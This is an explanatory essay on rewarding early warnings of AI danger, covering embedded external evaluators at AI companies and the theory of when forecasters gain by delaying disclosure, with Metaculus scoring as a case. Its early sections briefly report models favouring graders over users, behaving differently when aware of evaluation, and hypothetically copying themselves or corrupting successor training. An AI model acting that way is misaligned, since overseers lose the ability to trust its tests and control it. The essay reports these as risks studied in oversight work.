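# Rewarding Early Warnings in AI Risk Forecasting and Disclosure

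## What is an early warning about AI, and who sees the signs first?

An early warning about artificial intelligence is information that a serious AI danger is emerging, passed to someone able to act before the harm occurs. People who can give one include staff at the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), outside testers, academic researchers and forecasters. Any of them can speak as soon as something looks wrong, or wait until the evidence is firmer, the money is better or the personal risk is smaller. Companies, governments and websites run schemes that could affect that choice, such as prizes for accurate forecasts, payments for finding software flaws, legal duties to report accidents, and protection for employees who go to a regulator. Most of these schemes predate concern about advanced AI, and it is not obvious that they make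 people speak sooner.

Under this definition, an early warning can be private. An engineer who tells the one manager able to halt a training run has given an early warning, even if nobody outside the company hears of it. Even a widely read newspaper story is not a warning of damage that has already happened.

A false alarm is a warning about a danger that turns out not to exist. It can do harm by delaying a useful product or making people slower to believe the next warning. A true warning can also fail if it comes too late for anyone to use it. Evidence is usually thinnest at the start, so someone who speaks at the first odd result will be wrong more often than someone who waits for three more. But even a well-judged warning can turn out wrong. If a tester correctly puts the chance of a danger at one in five, the danger will fail to appear about four times out of five.

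### Signs of capability and signs of misalignment

A capability sign is evidence that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems, even if it never does so unprompted. A misalignment sign is evidence that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Either sign can appear without the other. For example, an obedient model may be very good at hacking, and a weak model may cheat on its tests.

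In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. This closely fits the definition of an early warning, since the recipients could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months earlier than the previous trend implied, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The alarm was not false, but part of it was still unsettled two months later, well after the organisations that received it had to decide what to do.

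Misalignment signs tend to be harder to read. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the testing organisation's joint work with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on models in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a grader scores the model's output and the model adjusts to score higher. As training went on, models could come to favour what the grader preferred over what users asked for, or over what OpenAI's leadership had said it wanted. This drift shows up when someone compares versions of a model from different points in training, which a person who tests only the last version cannot do. Apollo Research and OpenAI also found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

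### Who can see what, and when

Company staff see the most, and see it first, because they have the training records and test results and use the model themselves, often long before customers do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) places some of the most severe risks in that period of internal use, when a misaligned model might set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Outsiders who can only chat with a model also cannot find out relevant facts about the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs a model and what it does when the monitoring detects something.

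Outside testers have usually come in later. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these evaluations included tests of deception, long unsupervised tasks, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. But Apollo Research says that until recently outside evaluations often used the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. It says such tests could not have caught the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

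Companies have begun to give some assessors earlier access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

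Researchers who work on released models generally don't need permission to publish, and there are far more of them. But they can't study a model until it is released, and they never see models that a company keeps for internal use. Forecasters rely on what others have made public, so they can be months behind.

Anthropic's reports on automated research show how wide that gap can be. A company whose models do much of the work of building better models may advance faster than anyone can check the results, so a speed-up in AI research counts as a capability sign. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to non-public material and agreed with the conclusion, but found the published evidence inadequate to support it.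 The argument drew on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Evidence that accumulated after the model's release, including the lack of any public report that it had automated a key field, helped persuade METR. Such evidence can reasonably build confidence that a danger was absent, but only after the fact. METR asked for more leading indicators.

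*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August report in which Anthropic described how much AI had sped up its research. The public version called the speed-up significant but less than a doubling. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

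A forecaster who read only the public text would have inferred a firmer "no" than Anthropic held in private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that it was plausible they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

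### What the assessors may publish

Whether an outside evaluator's access leads to a warning, and who receives it, depends a good deal on the contract. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October.

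Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team "employee-like access" and said that METR would publish its results. The company said it would keep some information private because part of it could help malicious actors and part, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The team has six members, who have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

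Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could state their broadest conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it printed a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning that relies on it, which is a problem here because METR considered much of the hidden evidence open to more than one interpretation.

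A month before the October terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and METR is too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The November publications weaken the complaint about closeness a little, since METR published a judgement less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own wording, but they do not weaken the complaint about revocable authority.

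In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The detailed terms differ by assessor.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest,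 Apollo can tell readers so. METR is assigned to investigate misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the tightest limits on publication. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It may not publish results about internal-only models, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete, unredacted findings. If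 Transluce found signs of deception in an unreleased model, the committee would receive the finding, but the public would learn of it only if the same behaviour also appeared in a released model. By the definition above, the finding can still be an early warning if the committee is able and willing to act on it.

Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) focused on the conversations that assessors will miss. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. "They help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said of employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.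 OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The objection about conversations seems the most serious for early warnings, because a first suspicion is more likely to surface in a chat between colleagues than in a finished test report.

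### The schemes, and what a scoring rule does

A reward for speed is any rule that pays or protects a person more for revealing information sooner. A reward for waiting is any rule that pays or protects a person more for revealing it later, whether or not anyone meant it to. The main schemes that could carry one or the other are these:

- Forecasting platforms give points, and sometimes prize money, to people who put probabilities on stated events, and settle the scores once the outcome is known.
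- Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a trader can profit at the outcome or earlier, by selling after the price has moved.
- Bug bounties pay outside researchers for reporting a flaw privately to the company that can fix it, usually after the company has confirmed the flaw and usually only to whoever reported it first.
- Incident-reporting rules pay nobody, but threaten a company with penalties if it fails to tell an authority about a serious incident within a deadline.
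- Whistleblower awards pay an insider a share of the money that an authority collects because of the insider's report, once it has collected it.
- Whistleblower protections forbid an employer to punish an insider for a report that the law covers, from the moment the insider makes it.

Forecasting platforms score probability forecasts with proper scoring rules, which reward honesty independently of speed. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. The best-known example is quadratic. If $q$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the penalty is $(q-x)^2$.

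Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that some company will restrict a new model over its hacking ability before the end of the year, and the penalty is the squared error of the forecast. Stating 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.49 if the restriction happens and 0.09 if it does not, so the expected penalty is $0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21$. Stating 0.5 to get attention, or 0.1 to seem level-headed, raises the expected penalty to 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and states $q$ has an expected penalty of $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=p$, so stating the true belief minimizes the expected penalty.

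So the rule penalizes exaggerating a danger and playing it down equally. But the formula doesn't account for when a forecast is made. If nothing new comes to light between January and November, the forecaster can expect the same penalty for saying 0.3 in either month, so any reason to say it in January has to come from another part of the scheme.

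## When does someone with private information gain by waiting?

The timing of a forecast starts to matter when other people forecast the same event, because each of them can learn from what the others say. The effect is easiest to see under a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised for prediction markets. The market has a current forecast at all times, and anyone may replace it. Once the outcome is known, each person who replaced a forecast receives

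$$S(\text{new forecast}) - S(\text{previous forecast}),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule that gives better forecasts higher scores.

Take $S = -(q-x)^2$, the quadratic penalty with a minus sign. Suppose the market puts the chance that a company will restrict a new model at 2%, and a trader, Alice, moves it to 10%. If the company restricts the model, Alice gains $0.9604 - 0.81 = 0.1504$. If it doesn't, she loses $0.01 - 0.0004 = 0.0096$. She cannot change the score of the forecast she replaced, so if she has only one turn, she still does best by stating her true belief.

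A trader who gets two turns may do better by not trading honestly. In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* (2007), Chen, Reeves and colleagues named two ways this can happen. Bluffing means betting against one's own information to mislead others and profit later from correcting them. Strategic reticence means staying silent or moving the forecast only part of the way toward one's true estimate. The researchers also studied a different kind of market, in which the winners split a pool of money, and found that traders there may hold back when they expect much better-informed people to trade after them.

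### Alice, Bob and Alice

The smallest game in which timing matters has three turns. Alice speaks, then Bob, then Alice again. Each has some private evidence about the outcome, called a signal. Bob on his only turn and Alice on her last are both honest, because neither has a later turn. That leaves the question of what Alice should do on her first turn.

When the payments are added up, each intermediate forecast's score counts once as a gain for the person who made it and once as a loss for the person who replaced it, so the total is $S(\text{final}) - S(\text{initial})$. By the end Alice knows her own signal and can usually work out Bob's from his forecast, so the final forecast is the same whatever she did at the start. The total is therefore fixed, and Alice gets whatever Bob does not. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) proves that her best first move is the one that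 leaves Bob with the smallest expected reward. She should therefore speak at once if hearing the truth leaves Bob little to add, but hold back if it helps him add more.

In Ban's example, an expert gets a private signal on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, the expert gets another on Tuesday, and the outcome $x$ becomes public on Wednesday. Each signal is equally likely to be $x+\epsilon$ or $x-\epsilon$, and nobody knows the size of the error $\epsilon$. One signal does not reveal $x$, but two different signals do, because $x$ lies halfway between them. If $x$ were 50 and $\epsilon$ were 3, each signal would be 47 or 53, and anyone who had seen both numbers would know that $x$ is 50.

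Suppose the expert reveals the Sunday signal. Monday's signal differs from it with probability 50%, in which case the public knows $x$ before the expert can speak again. If the two signals match, Tuesday's signal identifies $x$ half the time, so the expert can announce the exact answer with an overall probability of 25%. An expert who says nothing on Sunday has three signals by Tuesday, two private and one public, and fails to learn $x$ only if all three match, which happens with probability 25%. The expert can therefore announce the exact answer with probability 75%.

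By staying silent, the expert gives up the payment for a rough forecast on Sunday. But under the logarithmic scoring rule, where the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, the value of knowing a continuous quantity exactly has no upper limit. The expert should therefore hide the Sunday signal. According to Ban, the same is true under any rule that values exact forecasts sufficiently above inexact ones. The expert never lies, but the public goes without the expert's evidence for two days.

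### Substitutes and complements

Write $V(A)$ for the expected score of someone who knows signal $A$, $V(A,B)$ for someone who knows both signals, and $V(\varnothing)$ for someone who knows neither. The signals are informational substitutes if $B$ adds less once $A$ is known:

$$V(A,B) - V(A) \le V(B) - V(\varnothing).$$

They are informational complements if the inequality is reversed. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, illustrate both with the weather. A barometer reading and a glance at a cloudy sky are probably substitutes for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because either one makes the other less useful. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain depends on how close together the two are. In an AI company, one engineer might know that a model can break out of its test environment, and another might know that the environment has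 an unguarded connection to the internet. These facts are complements because neither is very alarming without the other.

Whether signals are substitutes depends partly on how their errors are related. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) consider buyers who each own one item from a batch made with either good or bad materials. The buyers' signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the quality of the batch is known, whether one buyer's item breaks doesn't help predict whether another's will. They prove that with such signals, under the logarithmic rule, the only equilibrium is for every trader to report honestly at the first opportunity. (In an equilibrium, no trader can gain by changing only their own strategy.) The proof assumes that traders care only about their average payoff, and that everyone knows how the signals relate to one another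 and to the outcome.

Voters are different because each vote is arguably independent of the others, and together the votes cause the result instead of reflecting it. When traders have signals like these, revealing them honestly and immediately is no longer an equilibrium. If trading can continue indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (2013), Gao, Zhang and Chen showed that traders with such signals "race to delay" when the number of turns is finite. A trader whose last turn comes late reveals nothing until those who finish earlier have had their last turns, and in the slowest equilibrium every trader waits for their own final turn. The result holds for the logarithmic rule and a fixed order of play that everyone knows. One of their examples is a jigsaw puzzle in which each player holds a piece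 and the market is about the finished picture. Gao and colleagues report that Jian and Sami ran such markets in the laboratory in 2010, and that behaviour matched the earlier theory when the order of trading was fixed in advance.

Chen and Waggoner combined these cases into one theory that covers any strictly proper scoring rule. If signals are substitutes in a strong sense, meaning that the inequality also holds for hints and partial disclosures, traders rush to reveal their information in every equilibrium. If signals are complements in the same strong sense, traders delay as long as they can. When signals are not strong substitutes, some order of trading has no equilibrium in which everyone rushes. A designer cannot always prevent delay by changing the scoring rule, because some sets of signals are complements under every rule.

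Many real cases lie between the two extremes. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, found that Alice may then do best by revealing part of what she knows. In one of their examples, her signal has two possible values. With one value she always sends the same message, and with the other she sends that message 18% of the time and a different, revealing one 82% of the time. When Bob sees the first message, he can't be sure which value she has. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that Alice commits to this plan before play starts, which is more plausible for someone who trades in many markets than for someone with a single secret.

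Whether Alice does best by reporting promptly and honestly depends heavily on the scoring rule. Ban examined forecasts of a continuous quantity when both players' signals follow normal distributions. Under the logarithmic rule, Alice reports promptly and honestly if the correlation between the signals is moderate. If the signals are equally accurate and there is no informative shared starting forecast, this holds for any correlation from −0.5 to just below 1. Under the quadratic rule, immediate honesty is not Alice's best strategy at any correlation in this setting. For some correlations, a small distortion would lose her money, but a large enough one would still earn her more than honesty.

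All these models give each person a fixed piece of private information. In *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017) instead studied an expert who gets new evidence every period while the public slowly catches up. Under the logarithmic rule, when everyone knows the expert's skill, the expert does best by reporting truthfully and updating at every new signal. This finding is encouraging for someone monitoring a long training run, where new results keep arriving, but less so for an employee who has happened upon one odd log file.

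### A rare danger

The quadratic rule favours waiting when an event is rare, as we hope serious AI dangers are on any given day. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, show this with an event whose prior probability is 2%. Each person gets a signal that is correct 80% of the time, and the signals are conditionally independent. The score is $1 - 2(q-x)^2$, the quadratic penalty doubled and subtracted from one. Someone who honestly states a probability $p$ expects a score of $1 - 2p(1-p)$, so before anyone reports, the expected score is $1 - 2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.9608$.

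The first person gets a signal of danger with probability $0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.2 = 0.212$. This raises the forecast to $0.016/0.212$, or about 7.5%. A reassuring signal lowers it to about 0.5%. The average score after one report is therefore

$$1 - 2\,(0.212 \times 0.0755 \times 0.9245 + 0.788 \times 0.0051 \times 0.9949) \approx 0.9625,$$

and the first reporter's expected reward is the improvement, $0.9625 - 0.9608 = 0.0017$. After two reports there are three possibilities. Two signals of danger (probability 0.052) put the forecast at 24.6%, one of each (0.32) return it to 2%, and two reassuring signals (0.628) bring it down to about 0.1%. The average score is now 0.9666. The same calculation gives 0.9728 after three reports and 0.9779 after four. The differences between successive scores make up the first row of this table.

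| Expected reward | 1st report | 2nd report | 3rd report | 4th report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score, before the reporter sees a signal | 0.0017 | 0.0041 | 0.0062 | 0.0051 |
| Quadratic score, after the reporter sees a signal of danger | 0.0062 | 0.0146 | 0.0195 | 0.0139 |
| Logarithmic score, before the reporter sees a signal | 0.0162 | 0.0153 | 0.0134 | 0.0109 |

The third report earns almost four times as much as the first, on average. The second row shows that for someone who has already seen a sign of danger, the reward is about three times as high for reporting third as for reporting first. Under the quadratic rule, the expected reward for a truthful report is twice the square of the distance it moves the forecast. One signal of danger moves a 2% forecast by only 5.5 percentage points, but after two earlier signals of danger, a third moves it from 24.6% to 56.6%. Everyone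 with a signal, including the first person to get one, would therefore rather report third, so, as Schoenebeck and colleagues point out, someone who expects to be first will wait.

With the same signals, the logarithmic rule rewards the first reporter most, as the bottom row shows. (Its units differ, so only comparisons along a row are meaningful.) The reason is that its expected score curves much more sharply at extreme probabilities. Its curvature is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at a probability of 50% but about 51 at 2%, while the curvature of this quadratic rule is 4 everywhere. The logarithmic rule therefore gives far more weight to a change from 2% to 7.5%. Chen and Waggoner recommend roughly this shape, with high curvature near the starting forecast and less further away, for a designer who wants people to speak early. They also noted the quadratic rule's weakness in an example with a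 90% prior and signals that are 80% accurate.

### Group payment, a single forecast, and discounting

Ban compares three ways of restoring honesty. One is group payment, which gives every participant the score of the final forecast. Because participants share the result, they gain nothing by misleading each other, but they also gain nothing by reporting sooner. Someone who knows nothing can also collect the payment by repeating the current forecast, so the cost rises with the number of participants.

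Another remedy is to pay each person only for their lowest-scoring forecast, so a second forecast can lower their payment but never raise it. This in effect limits each person to one forecast. People then forecast honestly but choose when to do so. Azar, Ban and Mansour found in an earlier paper that an expert who can forecast only once may pass up a chance to do so in the hope of a better one. People may also never disclose evidence they receive after forecasting, and the organiser has to stop them from returning under another name. The remedy seems badly suited to early warnings, since the first reading of an odd result usually needs revising.

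Discounting is the only one of the three that rewards speed. It multiplies a reward by a factor that shrinks over time. Chen and colleagues proposed multiplying the whole payment for the $i$-th trade by $\delta^{i-1}$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Traders could still bluff, but Chen and colleagues proved that with two traders who have independent signals, the market's forecast converges exponentially to the fully informed forecast. They also mention an experiment by Axelrod and colleagues in which a form of discounting encouraged early trades in a betting pool.

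Ban multiplies each forecast's score by a discount $k$ that falls over time. A forecaster who makes a new forecast at time $t$ is paid $k(t)S(\text{new}) - k(t')S(\text{previous})$, where $t'$ is the time of the previous forecast. Alice's early forecast then counts at nearly full weight, while Bob's later forecast, which she hopes to correct, counts for less, so she gains less by misleading him. For normally distributed signals, Ban proves that a steep enough discount makes everyone prompt and honest under both the logarithmic and the quadratic rule, unless the signals are perfectly correlated. Discounting is not guaranteed to work in the Sunday-to-Wednesday example, because there the outcome and one signal together determine what the other signals can be. As a side effect, Ban's version also pays people a little for repeating the current forecast, and removing this payment would bring back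 the incentive to mislead.

Suppose the organiser in the rare-event example multiplies the whole payment by $\delta$ at each step, as Chen and colleagues do. Going first beats going second only if $0.0017 > 0.0041\,\delta$, so $\delta$ must be below about 0.40, which means the reward must fall by at least about 60% per step. This compares average payments and is not an equilibrium, because it assumes that everyone else reports honestly and in order. With $\delta$ at about 0.40, the first four reporters would expect about 0.0017, 0.0016, 0.0010 and 0.0003. The third report improves the forecast most, yet it would earn only about 60% as much as the first. Someone whose evidence arrives late through no fault of their own would have little reason to report it.

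Ban suggests, partly as speculation, that the reward should shrink with each forecast rather than with time. The reward then falls quickly just after news prompts everyone to revise their forecasts, when the temptation to mislead is greatest, and slowly during quiet periods. The drawback for early warnings is that the reward for being first doesn't shrink until someone speaks, so a lone observer can withhold a warning sign for months without reducing their reward.

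### Delay and reputation without a scoring rule

Most people who notice a danger are not trading on it. They still have a reason to wait if they would like somebody else to take the trouble. Economists call a contest of this kind a war of attrition. Suppose two engineers have seen the same worrying result. If either reports it, both gain 10, but whoever reports pays a personal cost of 2, perhaps in lost goodwill. Each week of delay shrinks everything still to come by 10%. Either would rather report (and get 8) than let the matter drop, but would much rather the colleague did it. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each reports in a given week with a probability $r$ that makes reporting and waiting equally attractive:

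$$8 = 10r + (1-r) \times 0.9 \times 8.$$

This gives $r \approx 0.29$, so there is a 51% chance that neither engineer speaks in the first week, even though both know. With ten engineers, the chance of silence rises to about 69%, because each has more colleagues to rely on. Cutting the personal loss from speaking from 2 to 0.5 lowers the chance of silence for two engineers to about 12%. In this model, protecting the person who speaks rewards speed even if it pays them nothing, and it does more good than telling extra people.

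The only person who knows something can have a different motive for revealing it slowly. Chen and colleagues describe a standard result about ordinary financial markets, in which a single informed trader reveals information gradually because revealing it all at once would move the price before the trader had fully profited from it.

In work that Ban and colleagues review, Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled experts who want a reputation for being well informed. They argued that such experts generally won't tell the truth, because they have reason to imitate someone better informed. They also studied the order in which committee members should speak to avoid following one another.

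When a danger is rare, concern for reputation can easily keep people silent. In the rare-event example, someone who has seen one signal of danger believes the danger is 7.5% likely. If they raise an alarm then, and listeners remember only whether the danger turned out to be real, they will look wrong more than nine times in ten. After three signals of danger and no reassuring ones, the alarm would be right 57% of the time, so a cautious professional may well wait for the third signal.

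But the wish for standing can also produce exaggeration. Bayarri and DeGroot, whose work Ban and colleagues also review, studied experts whose opinions are combined in a weighted average, with the weights later adjusted for accuracy. They found that experts are honest only if they value their weight logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same to them. Experts who value it differently may gain by exaggerating. Suppose a little-known expert believes a danger is 7.5% likely, the consensus is 2%, and Bayes' rule sets the new weights. An honest forecast multiplies the expert's weight by about 1.16 on average. Claiming certainty multiplies it by 50 if the danger appears and by zero if it doesn't, for an average of about 3.8. An unknown expert with nothing to lose may therefore exaggerate while an established expert with the same evidence stays silent, and listeners will find it hard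 to tell from either how strong the evidence is.

### Better evidence and wasteful races

Waiting is sometimes sensible. Suppose that missing a real danger is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. A warning is worthwhile once the probability of danger passes $1/11$, or about 9%. In the rare-event example, one signal raises the probability to only 7.5%, but two raise it to 24.6%, so a tester who can repeat the test before any harm occurs should do so. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 5% and one signal is enough. A scheme that rewarded speed alone would lead the tester in the ten-to-one case to report too soon, and whoever receives the reports can investigate only a limited number.

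Paying only the first person to speak can also waste effort. Schoenebeck and colleagues mention "courtsiders", who attend tennis matches to send gamblers the results a few seconds before the broadcast. The US Open ejected 20 of them. In finance, a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago cut the round trip for a message from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds. The winners of such races make money, but everyone else would have had the same information a moment later.

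In their model, several people can each spend effort to find a piece of information worth 1 to society, and the first to report it wins a prize of 1. If several find it, each has an equal chance of being first. Suppose there are ten people, and each person's chance of success is three times the effort they spend, so an effort of 0.1 gives a 30% chance. If a planner set the same effort level for everyone and chose the best one for society, the group would find the information about 70% of the time at a total cost of 0.38, leaving society 0.32 better off. When the ten compete for the prize, they find it about 97% of the time but spend a total of 0.97, leaving society no better off.

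As a remedy, Schoenebeck and colleagues propose a market that pays each person for what their report adds to the value of the group's information, where that value falls over time. Under their assumptions, people in such a market report honestly and on time, and put in the amount of effort that is best for society. But the organiser has to know how fast the value falls, which varies enormously between cases. Learning a tennis score a few seconds early is worth nothing to the public, while a week's notice that a model has learned to break into other companies' systems could be worth a great deal. If ten teams spent heavily to find that out, the extra certainty might justify the spending.

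## Do forecasting platforms reward early forecasts?

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people put probabilities on future events, scores a forecast for every moment it stands. Someone who sees a danger before the crowd can therefore earn more points by forecasting early. But explaining the forecast to everyone else usually lowers the forecaster's score.

### How Metaculus scores a forecast

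According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, both of the site's main scores derive from the logarithmic rule. The baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who gives every outcome the same chance. On a yes-or-no question it equals $100(1+\log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A forecast of 50% scores 0, while a forecast of 80% scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question:

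$$100 \times (\ln p - \text{the average of } \ln p \text{ among the other forecasters}).$$

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so one person can gain points only if others lose them.

Metaculus averages each score from the question's opening to its scheduled close. A forecast stands until its author changes it, and the days before a person's first forecast count as zero, so anyone who expects to score above zero has a reason to forecast as soon as the question opens. Metaculus also records coverage, the share of the question's lifetime during which a person had a forecast standing.

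A spot score uses the same formulas but counts only the forecast standing at one set time. Unless the organiser chooses another time, this is when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many questions, usually for two or three days but sometimes for weeks in tournaments.

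Suppose a question runs for 100 days, the crowd stays at 30% throughout, and the answer is yes. Forecaster A says 70% from the first day. Forecaster B says nothing for 80 days and then says 95%. If the crowd is large enough that neither of them affects its average, A's score is $100\ln(0.70/0.30) \approx 85$ for all 100 days, and B's is $100\ln(0.95/0.30) \approx 115$ for only the last 20.

| Peer score | A: 70% from day 1 | B: 95% for the last 20 days |
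|---|---|---|
| Averaged over the question's life | 85 | 23 |
| Spot score on day 90 | 85 | 115 |
| Spot score when the crowd forecast appears, on day 3 | 85 | 0 |

A spot score taken late in the question rewards waiting, since B can spend 80 days gathering evidence without penalty. The time average and the default spot score both favour A.

A also takes the bigger risk. If the answer had been no, A would have lost 85 points and B only about 53, even though B was far more confident. But if A's belief of 70% is sound, A can expect $0.7 \times 85 - 0.3 \times 85 = 34$ points over the whole question, and each day of delay reduces that by a third of a point. For a rare danger, someone with good reason to say 7.5% when the crowd says 2% would gain 132 points if it happens and lose about 6 if it doesn't. The expected gain is about 4.6 points, and it also shrinks with each day of delay.

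### When the event comes early

If the event happens before the scheduled close, Metaculus scores the remaining days as zero, so a forecaster who correctly predicted a danger earns less the sooner it arrives. If the question in the example had resolved on day 40, A would have earned 34 points instead of 85. Without this rule the platform would encourage false alarms, though new users often find it unfair.

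Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed why, using the rule that Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, then applied. The site used the quadratic penalty and averaged it only up to the moment the question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and that otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves no. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the forecaster's entire score. If it doesn't, they make up only $2/52$ of it. The forecaster's expected penalty for saying $q$ during the first two weeks, and zero afterwards, is

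$$0.1\,(1-q)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,q^2,$$

and the value of $q$ that makes this smallest is about 74%. Someone who honestly believes 10% does best by announcing 74%. Counting the unused days as zero multiplies the first term by $2/52$ as well, and the best answer returns to 10%.

Sempere and Lawsen pointed out that this distortion could have affected a question about nuclear war opened at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. Good Judgment told them that it already knew of the flaw and that its in-house platform for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) used a proper rule.

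### Why Metaculus averages over time, and what it costs

Metaculus says it averages scores over time to encourage people to keep their forecasts current and to offer the public accurate forecasts at every moment. It prefers the logarithmic rule because it is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, where Metaculus expects many of the most consequential events to fall. As the rare-event example showed, the logarithmic rule also favours whoever reports such a danger first.

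The main drawback Metaculus acknowledges is that forecasters must keep updating their forecasts. Someone with excellent judgement who forgets to update may score badly, so the score partly reflects how much free time a forecaster has. Metaculus has considered counting only a forecaster's last forecast before the crowd's forecast is revealed, or only the forecast in place a tenth of the way through the question's duration. Either option would remove the need for constant updating but would not reward forecasters for using evidence that emerged later.

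Another drawback is that the leaderboard ranking people by their average peer score can discourage them from joining a question late, even when they have important information. Suppose someone has averaged 20 points over 40 questions and learns something important halfway through another question. If they join and beat the crowd by 20 points for the remaining half, they score 10, which lowers their average to 19.8. Someone who cares about rank is therefore better off not forecasting. Metaculus has suggested weighting each score by how long the forecast stood, which would leave the average at 20.

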